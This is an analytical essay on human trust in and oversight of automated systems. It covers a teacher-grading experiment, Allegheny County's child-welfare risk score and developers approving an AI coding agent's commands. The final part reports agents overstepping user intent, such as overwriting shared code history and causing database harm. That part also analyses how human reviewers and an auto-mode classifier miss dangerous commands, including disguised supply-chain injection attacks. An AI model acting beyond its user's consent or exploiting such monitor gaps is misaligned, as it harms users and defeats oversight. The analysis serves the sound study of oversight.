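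Someone who bases trust on calculated reliability might have some reason to be patient with a human adviser, who could be tired today and fine tomorrow. An avatar gives them no such reason, because a face on the screen doesn't indicate why the software is failing. Jones's account fits better, since optimism about someone's goodwill makes their errors easier to excuse. But the experiment did not show that participants believed the avatar meant well. They may just have noticed its errors less.

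Losing trust slowly can be useful when errors are bad luck, but harmful when they reflect a real decline. Suppose the invoice system is still right 95% of the time and has just made one bad mistake. A clerk who loses trust and opens the next 50 invoices gives up 250 minutes of expected savings. Now suppose the system's accuracy has fallen to 80%. Approving on sight then loses ten minutes per invoice on average, so a clerk who keeps doing so for another 50 invoices because of a friendly avatar loses 500 minutes. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an algorithm usually falls quickly after visible errors, especially on tasks that people consider easy. A designer could add a human-like manner to prevent this overreaction, but it would also slow the clerk's response to a real fault. A running count of recent errors would help in both cases.

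### The same wrong mark with two labels

A simpler way to study social treatment of AI is to keep the output fixed and change only who appears to have produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of five out of ten, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers out of five, which deserved an eight, or only one, which deserved a two. A list showed which answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. The teachers then gave their own mark.

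A teacher who wanted only to mark accurately would have ignored the label, because the list already determined the correct mark. But when the original mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as AI's. Their marks were on average 1.39 points from the correct mark when the error seemed to come from a colleague and 1.59 points when it seemed to come from AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers and regions, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the correct mark by 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label.

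When the original mark was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label may still have had an effect on lenient marks, because the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 0.6 points to an increase of about 0.4, which includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

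Goulas and colleagues also asked teachers to rate the grader's ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and reasoning. They suggest that perceived ability explains 73% of the effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility 47%, though these figures come from separate analyses and overlap. The ability explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings, because teachers considered the AI less able than the human colleague in both cases, although the difference was smaller for harsh marks. If teachers were more willing to leave an error standing when they thought the grader more able, they should have corrected the AI more than the human. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so the ratings may partly be justifications of that choice.

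Perceived intentions, the survey measure closest to what Baier and Jones meant by goodwill, did not significantly account for the effect on harsh marks either. Perhaps teachers saw a strict mark as rigorous when it came from a machine and as unfair when it came from a colleague. Institutional trust might produce this pattern if teachers saw the AI as an official standard, but the experiment did not test that.

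The stakes were also low. The researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey but did not reward accurate marking, and each teacher made only one decision about an imaginary student. The experiment is better evidence that a label can change teachers' corrections than of how large the change would be in a school.

The study of teachers also suggests that human-likeness doesn't always make people defer. De Visser's participants kept trusting human-like advisers for longer, while the teachers corrected less of an overly harsh mark when it came from a less human-like source. A slow loss of trust and a reluctance to overrule a single mark may have different causes, so a designer can't fix both by making the system seem more or less like a person.

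### Trust as a moral relationship

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) want to make relational trust a basis for designing AI. They object to frameworks, including the European Commission's, that treat trustworthiness as a property engineers can build in and auditors can certify. They argue that trust involves accepting vulnerability within a moral relationship, and that calculations of risk cannot capture this. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, and propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and publicity about design. Developers would work with affected communities throughout a system's life instead of consulting them once.

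The proposal by Amugongo and colleagues treats the relationship as one between people, with AI as the go-between, so it avoids the mistake of requiring a program to have goodwill. This also fits Hawley's account, since developers can make commitments that communities can hold them to. Amugongo and colleagues do not treat distrust as a defect to correct, because people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust a system that passes every audit. They also warn that designers who encourage over-reliance or emotional attachment violate the honesty and respect that the relationship requires.

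They illustrate the principles with cases from healthcare and education, but do not compare how well people catch errors. A good relationship with the developers gives an overseer little information about the system's next output. A nurse who has worked with a development team for years may rightly trust them to fix faults and admit mistakes. That trust could make the nurse quicker to report problems, but it could also make it feel rude to doubt the system's latest recommendation, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

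Even without a relationship with an AI, overseers may fail to adjust their trust in it as evidence comes in. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. According to a summary by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, people's existing attitudes to AI predicted their performance best. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who liked automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Neither a bonus nor the accuracy of the AI's early suggestions made a meaningful difference, but people made fewer corrections when they had to type in the corrected value. Someone weighing only costs and benefits would have responded to all three, but the participants responded mainly to the effort. Money had less influence here than in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

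This makes it hard to blame relational cues alone when overseers are slow to learn. It also makes such cues riskier, because a friendly manner would influence people who may already be paying too little attention to the system's record. Designers could use a moral test suggested by Baier, that a trusting relationship is sound only if it would survive each side learning what the other is relying on. A vendor could tell the clerk that the software has a warm voice because people approve more payments when they hear it. If the clerk would then start opening more invoices, the vendor should remove the voice from the approval screen. Having a named person at the vendor answer fault reports would pass the test, because the clerk loses nothing by knowing why that person is there.

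## Child-welfare screeners and a risk score

Institutional trust, like the clerk's trust in the auditors, matters most where people can't practically check for themselves. Since 2016, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a computer-generated risk score without being able to see how it is calculated. For more than a year some of the scores were wrong, which let researchers examine how much the staff had been relying on them.

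### Trusting roles and rules

In *Trust and Power*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust in people from trust in systems, such as money or scientific expertise. Someone who accepts a banknote doesn't need an opinion about the central banker's character. They assume that the system and its internal controls work. Luhmann thought people couldn't manage without such trust, because nobody can check more than a tiny part of what they depend on.

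In a 1986 study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920, Lynne Zucker described three sources of trust. Trust can come from past exchange, as when a shopkeeper gives credit to a customer who has always paid; from shared characteristics, such as family or ethnic background; or from institutions, such as professional licences and insurance. Zucker argued that immigration, internal migration and business failures had disrupted trust between people who knew or resembled each other, and that institutions grew partly to replace it. New software has no past dealings with its users and no background in common with them, so at first most trust in it has to come from institutions.

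In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Anthony Giddens used "expert systems" to mean bodies of professional and technical knowledge, not software. The public meets these systems at "access points", through people such as doctors or cabin crew. The crew's calm manner reassures passengers who will never see the engine, and a bad experience at an access point can damage trust in the whole system. For a family in Allegheny County, the hotline worker is an access point to the child-welfare agency, and the worker's own access point to the risk score is the team that maintains it.

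Trust in an institution can be reasonable. An airline passenger would learn nothing from inspecting the engine, but may know that the inspectors are trained, that a careless airline can lose its licence and that crashes are rare. A calculating passenger would treat these facts as indirect evidence about the engine. Most passengers probably board without weighing them, because that is what people do with airlines, which makes their trust non-instrumental.

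The arrangement fails when each party assumes that another has checked. If one careful check catches 90% of errors, two careful people who check independently will miss one error in 100. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only half, they will miss 25 in 100, more than the 10 that one careful person would miss alone.

### What the score predicts and who sees it

The hotline takes reports about children who may be suffering abuse or neglect. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. Staff can "screen in" the other reports, which mostly concern neglect, for investigation or screen them out. These discretionary reports make up about four-fifths of the total, according to *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

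The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff with the discretionary reports. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which combined two statistical models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Both used county records, including earlier welfare cases, criminal history and use of behavioural health services. Each model produced a score from 1 to 20 for every child in the report, and staff saw only the highest score.

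The score gives little information about whether a child is in danger today. A child with no food in the house and no county records may score low, while a teenager who skips school may score high because the family has a long file. The current version predicts only removal from home. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the prediction as the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order removal within two years.

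A call screener takes the call, searches the records, forms a view of the case, runs the tool and makes a recommendation. A supervisor then reads the report and the score and decides. When the removal score is 18 or more, the tool shows a "mandatory screen-in" label. The supervisor can screen the report out only by overriding the label and recording the reasons. The caseworkers who visit the family don't see the score.

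Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that machine outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules. The label is a good example, because the county decided what its staff would have to do when a score was 18.

Staff inclined to trust institutions had considerable evidence to support that trust. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page, describes a multi-year process of competitive tendering, community engagement, validation and ethical review. The county also commissioned outside evaluations of how the tool worked in practice.

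### When the scores were wrong

Even so, the live system had a fault. Some database queries returned zero instead of a family's actual history, so some scores were wrong between the launch in August 2016 and the end of 2017. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the fault to examine whether staff followed the incorrect scores.

The study compared the score that staff saw with the score that the model should have produced, as recalculated later. It covered 11,802 discretionary reports from before and after the launch. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not that score was correct.

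| Discretionary reports | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports, both before and after the launch | about 45% |
| Recalculated score of "mandatory", before the launch | 58% |
| Recalculated score of "mandatory", after the launch | 71% |
| Labelled "mandatory" on screen | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" on screen by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

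Staff therefore overrode 34% of the mandatory labels they saw, and 43% of the mistaken ones. They were also about twice as likely to investigate a report with a middling score when the score should have been higher. The investigations tended to support these decisions. Of the reports that staff screened in with a displayed score of 11–15, caseworkers provided services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, and in 15% of the others.

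A calculating screener with access to the records would have behaved much like this, using the score as a summary and discounting it when it conflicted with the file. A screener who relied on the county's assurances and stopped reading the files would have overridden correct and mistaken labels equally often.

The correction was only partial. Staff still investigated 57% of the reports that carried the label by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected for scores that were too high but below the top range. That would make sense if staff feared missing a child in danger more than troubling a safe family.

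The study has other limits besides the lack of random assignment. A "correct" score is only what the formula should have produced, which may not match the child's actual risk. Some records also changed after the original call, for example when staff identified a different perpetrator. If an investigation turned up information that raised the recalculated score, the investigated report would look as if it had originally scored too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the database fault did.

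Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, the rise should not have appeared among reports whose displayed scores were too low. Perhaps the launch made staff read the files more carefully, or the reports with scores that were too low were worrying in ways that the earlier ones were not.

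De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these staff had learned to screen calls without a score and could still see the underlying records. Staff who have never worked without the tool may not do as well.

### What the staff said

In 2021 researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same visits as Cheng and colleagues' paper, so the two papers' accounts of what staff said are not independent of each other.

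Staff mostly explained their disagreements with the tool by citing what they knew about the case. In one case, the score seemed to be high because of a father's record, but the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Separated parents sometimes reported each other repeatedly, and the tool counted each report as a sign of risk. The screener who had spoken to the parents could tell that they were in a custody dispute.

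The screeners knew much less about the tool, because the county had deliberately told them little about how it worked so that they couldn't manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. They guessed scores before running it, and sometimes ran it with and without a relative to see what changed. Many of their conclusions were right, but some screeners believed that larger families always scored higher, when in fact the number of children lowered the score. One screener complained that using the tool was like "religious faith", which is fairly close to institutional trust without any checking.

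Several people felt pressure to agree with the score. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody had announced an acceptable rate, but staff believed they sometimes exceeded one, and some said they had agreed with a score against their own judgement. One screener claimed the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched this person change a recommendation to "screen in" after seeing a high score, although it was too low to trigger the label.

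Staff had poor relations with the people behind the tool. They could comment on a score in a text box, but they rarely got a useful answer, and the replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some stopped commenting. Staff believed that they now disagreed with the tool less often than before, and by their account they had come to rely on it more without trusting it more.

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes another child-welfare agency, where caseworkers came to trust a tool called 7ei. They used it in team meetings, under supervision, and trusted it partly because they learned from their colleagues as they used it. They also complained that it added to their workload. In Giddens's terms, they had a better access point, though 7ei was also simpler, which probably made it easier to trust.

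To see what difference the staff's disagreements made, Cheng and colleagues also compared actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues reran the figures in an *Extended Analysis* (2022) after the county supplied better data. Under the hypothetical policy, the screen-in rate would have been 67.9% for Black children and 50.0% for white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. When staff used the tool, the rates were 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

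The new data reversed another result. Cheng and colleagues had found the tool alone more accurate than staff using it. In the new analysis the tool was right 48.4% of the time and the staff 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. (The original paper's override rate for mandatory labels, 21% of children, also comes from the older data.)

The comparison was not quite fair to the staff because it counted an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again, whereas staff said they were judging immediate danger. *AI Mismatches* (2025) uses the tool as an example of a model that predicts something other than what its users need to know.

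### Calculation with a career at stake

On a rival reading, the staff were calculating rather than trusting anything, with better information than the tool had and their own careers also at stake.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a needless investigation costs 1 unit, counting the family's distress and the caseworker's time, and leaving a child in danger costs 9. By Coleman's reasoning, a supervisor should screen a report out only if the chance of danger, q, is below 10%. Now the mandatory label appears, and overriding it would cost her another 0.5 in paperwork and awkward questions. She should then screen out only if

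9q + 0.5 < 1 − q

which means that q must be below 5%. If she also expects the blame for a tragedy to be much worse when she has overridden a label, so that a missed danger costs 19 instead of 9, the threshold falls to 2.5%. At a 7% chance of danger, she investigates a family that she would otherwise have left alone, even if the label has not changed her opinion of the case at all.

This reading accounts for most of the evidence, including why staff overrode labels that the file contradicted, why they corrected low scores more readily than high ones and why they sometimes agreed against their own judgement. A supervisor who checks a case, disagrees with the score and complies because someone is counting overrides does not trust the score. She is responding to organisational pressure, which is easy to mistake for institutional trust. Institutional trust would have led her to open fewer records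 in the first place.

Some of the interviews fit this reading less well. A few staff objected to screening calls by long-term risk at all, because they thought their job was to deal with immediate danger. A more accurate prediction of removal would not answer that objection, because it is about their role. Others said they relied on the score when they were unsure or in a hurry, which either account can explain.

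The county could test why staff follow the score by changing one thing at a time. If it told staff it had stopped monitoring overrides, those who had followed the score to protect themselves would override it more often, while those who trusted the institution would carry on as before. If an outside evaluator withdrew its endorsement for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and staff already knew the error rates, only those relying on the endorsement would have reason to react. The county could also use logs of which records staff open before deciding to see whether an official endorsement leads them to check less.

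An experiment in a Colorado county tested part of this. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly assigned the cases in which workers saw a risk score. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The results suggested that the score freed screeners to concentrate on other details of the allegation. This supports the view that workers use a score as information, but the scores came without a default decision, so the experiment does not measure how much Allegheny's mandatory label adds.

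The override rate is a poor target for designers. A ceiling on overrides would have done the most harm in 2017, when the fault gave staff more reason to override. Designers would do better to follow up a sample of overrides, find out which were right and tell the staff. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool was introduced, call screeners never learned what happened to the families they had made recommendations about.

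### The tool since then, and the public's trust

The county introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018, according to Allegheny County (2019). Unlike the first, this version does not predict repeat reports or use public-benefit records, and after requests from staff it takes some account of the type of allegation. The county's web page still describes the tool as in use.

A Stanford team compared decisions from before the tool's launch with decisions from October 2019 to March 2021. According to Allegheny County DHS's summary, the chance of an investigation rose by two percentage points overall, but it fell for low-scoring children and rose for high-scoring ones. Other policies changed over the same period, so the tool may not explain all of these changes.

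Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in reports about Black children than reports about white children, and that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Two of the three authors belonged to the team that built the tool. Their result is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who credited the staff with reducing the tool's disparities, because Cheng and colleagues compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with staff before the tool. Stapleton and colleagues' figures also allow a before-and-after comparison, and they show a much smaller change, from 7.8 points to 7.1 by 2018.

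The reduction Rittenhouse and colleagues found was concentrated among high-scoring reports, where the default is to investigate. The default may therefore have contributed more to it than any trust staff had in the score.

Families affected by the tool must also decide whether to trust it, usually with less information than the staff have. Brown and colleagues, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, held workshops with affected communities and found that people's general distrust of the child-welfare system influenced how they felt about such tools.

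Surveys suggest that this is common. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as reliability monitoring, human oversight or independent checks. In a survey of 17 countries published in 2023, the same group found that trust in AI was most strongly related to confidence in existing safeguards and in the organisations that develop and govern AI. These are correlations between attitudes, and people who trust one thing often trust others. Also, few people would say in a survey that safeguards make them more suspicious.

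Human oversight appears on that list of assurances, so the public may be trusting a system because someone like the hotline supervisor is checking it. If the supervisor approves the system's outputs because the county's experts have endorsed it, each side is relying on the other. In Allegheny County the staff kept reading the files, but the public had no way of knowing that until researchers studied the faulty scores. An agency could give people better grounds for trust by regularly publishing how often its staff catch wrong scores.

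## Developers approving an agent's commands

Developers who work with AI coding agents see a line or two of code and an approve button, sometimes hundreds of times a day, whereas Allegheny County's hotline staff had a file to read for each report. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs programs on the developer's own computer. Until recently, it asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. If overseers ever trust out of habit, one would expect to see it here.

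### Trust that stops asking

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that one form of trust is no longer asking whether something will do its job. People with this attitude immediately accept that the thing will work, and they tend to deflect questions about whether they should. A novice climber tests the rope and goes over the reasons to think it's safe. An experienced climber depends on the rope just as much but doesn't think about it, which leaves more attention for the climb.

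Nguyen lost this kind of trust in other drivers after a head-on collision with one who had swerved across the road. Nguyen still relied on them as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but could not stop worrying about them. So trust can change while the truster's estimate of the other party's trustworthiness (Coleman's p) stays much the same.

Trust of this sort can be sensible, because nobody has enough attention to evaluate the ground before every step. Nguyen also separates what trust is from how someone came to it. A climber may decide to trust a rope because it has held many times before, but trusting it means no longer asking whether it will hold. People can also doubt something in general and still trust it in a particular case. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is and never questions her own recollection of breakfast. Similarly,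 a developer might sincerely say in a survey that coding agents make mistakes and then approve every command.

Strong enough reasons can still lead people to question what they trust. A walker won't start testing the pavement because of one uneven paving stone, but will after an earthquake. A developer with this attitude will therefore probably overlook small oddities in a command but stop at a glaring danger, if they read enough of the command to notice it.

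In *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (2005), the sociologist Guido Möllering describes routines as procedures that people perform regularly and whose sense they take for granted while performing them. Most parents, for example, don't fret each morning about the bus driver and teachers who will look after their child. But routine alone doesn't explain why they stay calm when the driver could still do something unexpected. In *The Leap of Faith* (2006), Möllering argues that trust also requires "suspension", in which people carry on as if the remaining uncertainty had been resolved in their favour. Trust in this sense requires uncertainty, so a developer who approves all of an agent's commands is trusting it on a machine full of customer data, but not on a sealed-off test machine.

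### How psychologists test for habit

Psychologists use a stricter test for habit, checking whether a response persists after its outcome loses its value. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it is full, or pairs the food with illness, and puts the rat back at the lever. If the rat presses as much as before, it is acting from habit, because the response no longer depends on wanting the food.

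Researchers have struggled to produce habits in people by repetition alone. In three experiments reported in *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans*, people trained for three days and practised one response four times as often as another, but the extra practice did not make that response more habitual. *Kicking the habit* (2018) adds that people whose behaviour seems habitual may know enough about its outcomes to be guided by them. *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits* (van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues) did find habitual slips, and found more of them when people had to hold something else in memory during the test. Developers in the middle of a project usually have a lot in memory too, but a thousand quick approvals are still not enough to establish a habit in this sense.

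Habituation, a different process from habit, could produce the same approvals. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two. A habit is a learned response that a cue sets off automatically, so a developer with a habit sees the request and presses the button anyway. Habituation is an involuntary weakening of attention to something that keeps appearing without consequence, so a habituated developer hardly notices the request.

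Vance and colleagues showed people security warnings over a five-day working week while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention to the warnings fell within each session and recovered only partly overnight, so it also fell across the week. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings much less by the end. People heeded warnings for longer when the appearance kept changing.

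That last result does not fit well with the view that people ignore warnings because they have concluded that reading them isn't worthwhile. A new background colour gives no information about how dangerous an app is, so it should not affect someone who is weighing the danger (unless they take it for a new kind of warning). Vance and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment in which people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession and then one with different contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

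### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may take a particular action. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting a piece of work. Anthropic suggests that many users approve permission prompts by reflex.

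The two figures don't establish that. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, so a 97% approval rate is compatible with careful reading. People also reject plans for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as preferring another approach. The comparison does rule out a general habit of saying yes to the agent. Any habit of approval must be specific to the permission prompt, much as Nguyen's climber trusts the rope without trusting the weather.

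Many developers had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Writing such a rule is a deliberate act, unlike clicking through a prompt. The developer decides once to stop reviewing certain commands, which fits Nguyen's description of deciding to stop asking.

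To find out what developers were catching with permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which an AI model decides which actions to block so the developer doesn't have to approve each one.

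The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a person review the commands that the classifier let through would have added very little. The testers caught only six of those 116 commands (about 5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, so the two checks would protect less than they would if their errors were independent.

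Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Unless the vendor chose the timing at random, some of this decline may come from differences between testers, because those who get through 50 prompts may click faster from the start. The early figure matters more. Five testers in six approved the dangerous command before they had much chance to form a habit, so most of the problem existed before the session began.

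### What asking is worth

These rates can go into the off-switch game's formula for the value of waiting, which averages the value of the actions a person permits. Suppose 1 command in 100 is dangerous and has a value of −100 if it runs, each harmless command is worth 1, and developers approve 97% of the harmless ones. Per hundred commands, the approved harmless ones are worth about 96 in total. If developers stop the dangerous one 13.6% of the time, it subtracts 86.4 on average, which leaves a little under 10, or about 0.10 per command.

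| Who decides | Dangerous commands stopped | Value per command |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the agent runs everything | 0% | −0.01 |
| Developer, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.01 |
| Developer, early in a session | 17% | 0.13 |
| Developer, average over the study | 13.6% | 0.10 |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.88 |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0.99 |

The classifier's row also assumes that it blocks 0.4% of harmless commands, the rate Anthropic measured for an earlier version on its own employees' work.

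On these assumptions, asking a developer to approve commands provides about a tenth of the benefit of asking a perfect judge, and almost none late in a session. If the burden of reading and answering a prompt is more than a tenth of the value of a harmless command, the average developer's review is no longer worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on how common dangerous commands are, and 1 in 100 is probably too high. In a study of agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, a category that includes an ordinary email to a customer. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, letting the agent run everything is worth 0.90 per command and asking the developer is worth 0.88, because refusing harmless commands loses more value than catching dangerous ones saves. At the testers' average catch rate, asking is better only if more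 than about 1 command in 450 is dangerous. After 50 prompts, the threshold rises to about 1 in 170. This calculation slightly underrates developers, because they have good reason to refuse some of the harmless commands.

### Habit or sensible inattention

Rational inattention, the economists' term for giving attention only where it is likely to be useful, explains much of what the testers did. They were working on someone else's project in a test environment, and the published account mentions no penalty for approving a bad command. They may also have assumed, correctly, that a research company wouldn't let a study wipe a disk, which would be institutional trust.

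A tester who calculated whether each command was worth reading would even have become less careful during the session. Suppose, for illustration, that reading a command takes ten seconds, always reveals any danger, and saves the tester five minutes of repairs if the command is dangerous. Reading is then worthwhile only while the chance of danger is above one in 30. A common rule for learning from experience puts that chance at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless commands, which is about 14% after five and 2% after 50. A tester following this rule would stop reading after 28 harmless commands. Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from missed failures therefore applies to the testers too.

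Some evidence comes from real developers, who have more to lose. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used an AI model to grade them for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. So some developers let serious harm through on their own projects. But users chose their own mode, and their tasks may have differed between modes. These rates also don't apply to ordinary work, because the sample included only flagged sessions.

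In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people checked more carefully for a larger bonus, which supports the rational explanation. Habituation better explains why phone users heeded warnings for longer when the design kept changing. Both processes are probably at work among developers, but the tester study doesn't show how much each contributes, because it varied neither the stakes nor what testers knew about the danger.

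A better experiment would randomly vary both the fine for approving a dangerous command ($1 or $10) and the number of prompts before that command appears (five or 60). Researchers could tell every tester that 1 command in 50 is dangerous, so that a run of harmless ones wouldn't suggest that the next is safer. If reading a command takes five cents' worth of time, it saves an average of two cents with the $1 fine and 20 cents with the $10 fine. Testers who weigh these amounts would skip the reading at $1 and do it at $10, regardless of how many prompts came before. Tiredness could raise the cost of reading, but it would have to quadruple that cost before skipping made sense at $10. If testers facing the $10 fine still caught far fewer dangerous commands after 60 prompts than after five, rational inattention would be a poor explanation.

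That design would not separate people who never read the command from people who press the button regardless. To separate them, researchers need the psychologists' test, which a planted command doesn't provide because a tester who hasn't read it doesn't know that the outcome of approving has changed. Researchers could instead announce halfway through a session that every approval from now on will cost the tester a dollar and every refusal will cost nothing. Testers would then know to refuse without reading the command. Those who kept pressing "approve" would be showing habit in the strict sense, and work by van Timmeren and colleagues suggests that they would slip more often if they also had to remember something.

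### A company testing its own product

Anthropic ran these comparisons on a product it sells, and published them when it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. In October it said it would extend the setting to most Claude apps. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to conclude that human review works poorly. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation.

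Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The safety company Apollo Research later tested the classifier with deliberate attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

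Willison worries most about attacks that look routine. A software package might come with instructions to download some files with a second package before running its tests, and the second package would steal data. The download command would look ordinary to a classifier, and probably to a careful developer.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to talk it into a bad decision. A developer who reads the agent's confident account of why a command is safe lacks that protection, but also knows things that appear nowhere in the session, such as which database the sales team is using that afternoon. Anthropic concedes in the engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes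 to live systems. The tester study provides little evidence of how many people review that carefully.

### What experienced users watch

A study from six months earlier gives a more favourable picture of the same product's users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people changed their supervision of Claude Code as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

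Interruptions did not fall as users gained experience, which suggests that experience does more than make people complacent. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Someone whose trust rests only on calculating the risks might well do the same. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is roughly what we would expect if people matched their reliance to the agent's reliability, although an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded.

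The rise in interruptions could also have causes other than better oversight. Someone who has turned off the approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who dislike the agent stop using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more willing to trust it from the beginning. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubles, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

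The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate, because they show that experienced users are paying attention, but mostly to whether the work is going well. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of interruptions, users stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller shares came from users who already had what they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons.

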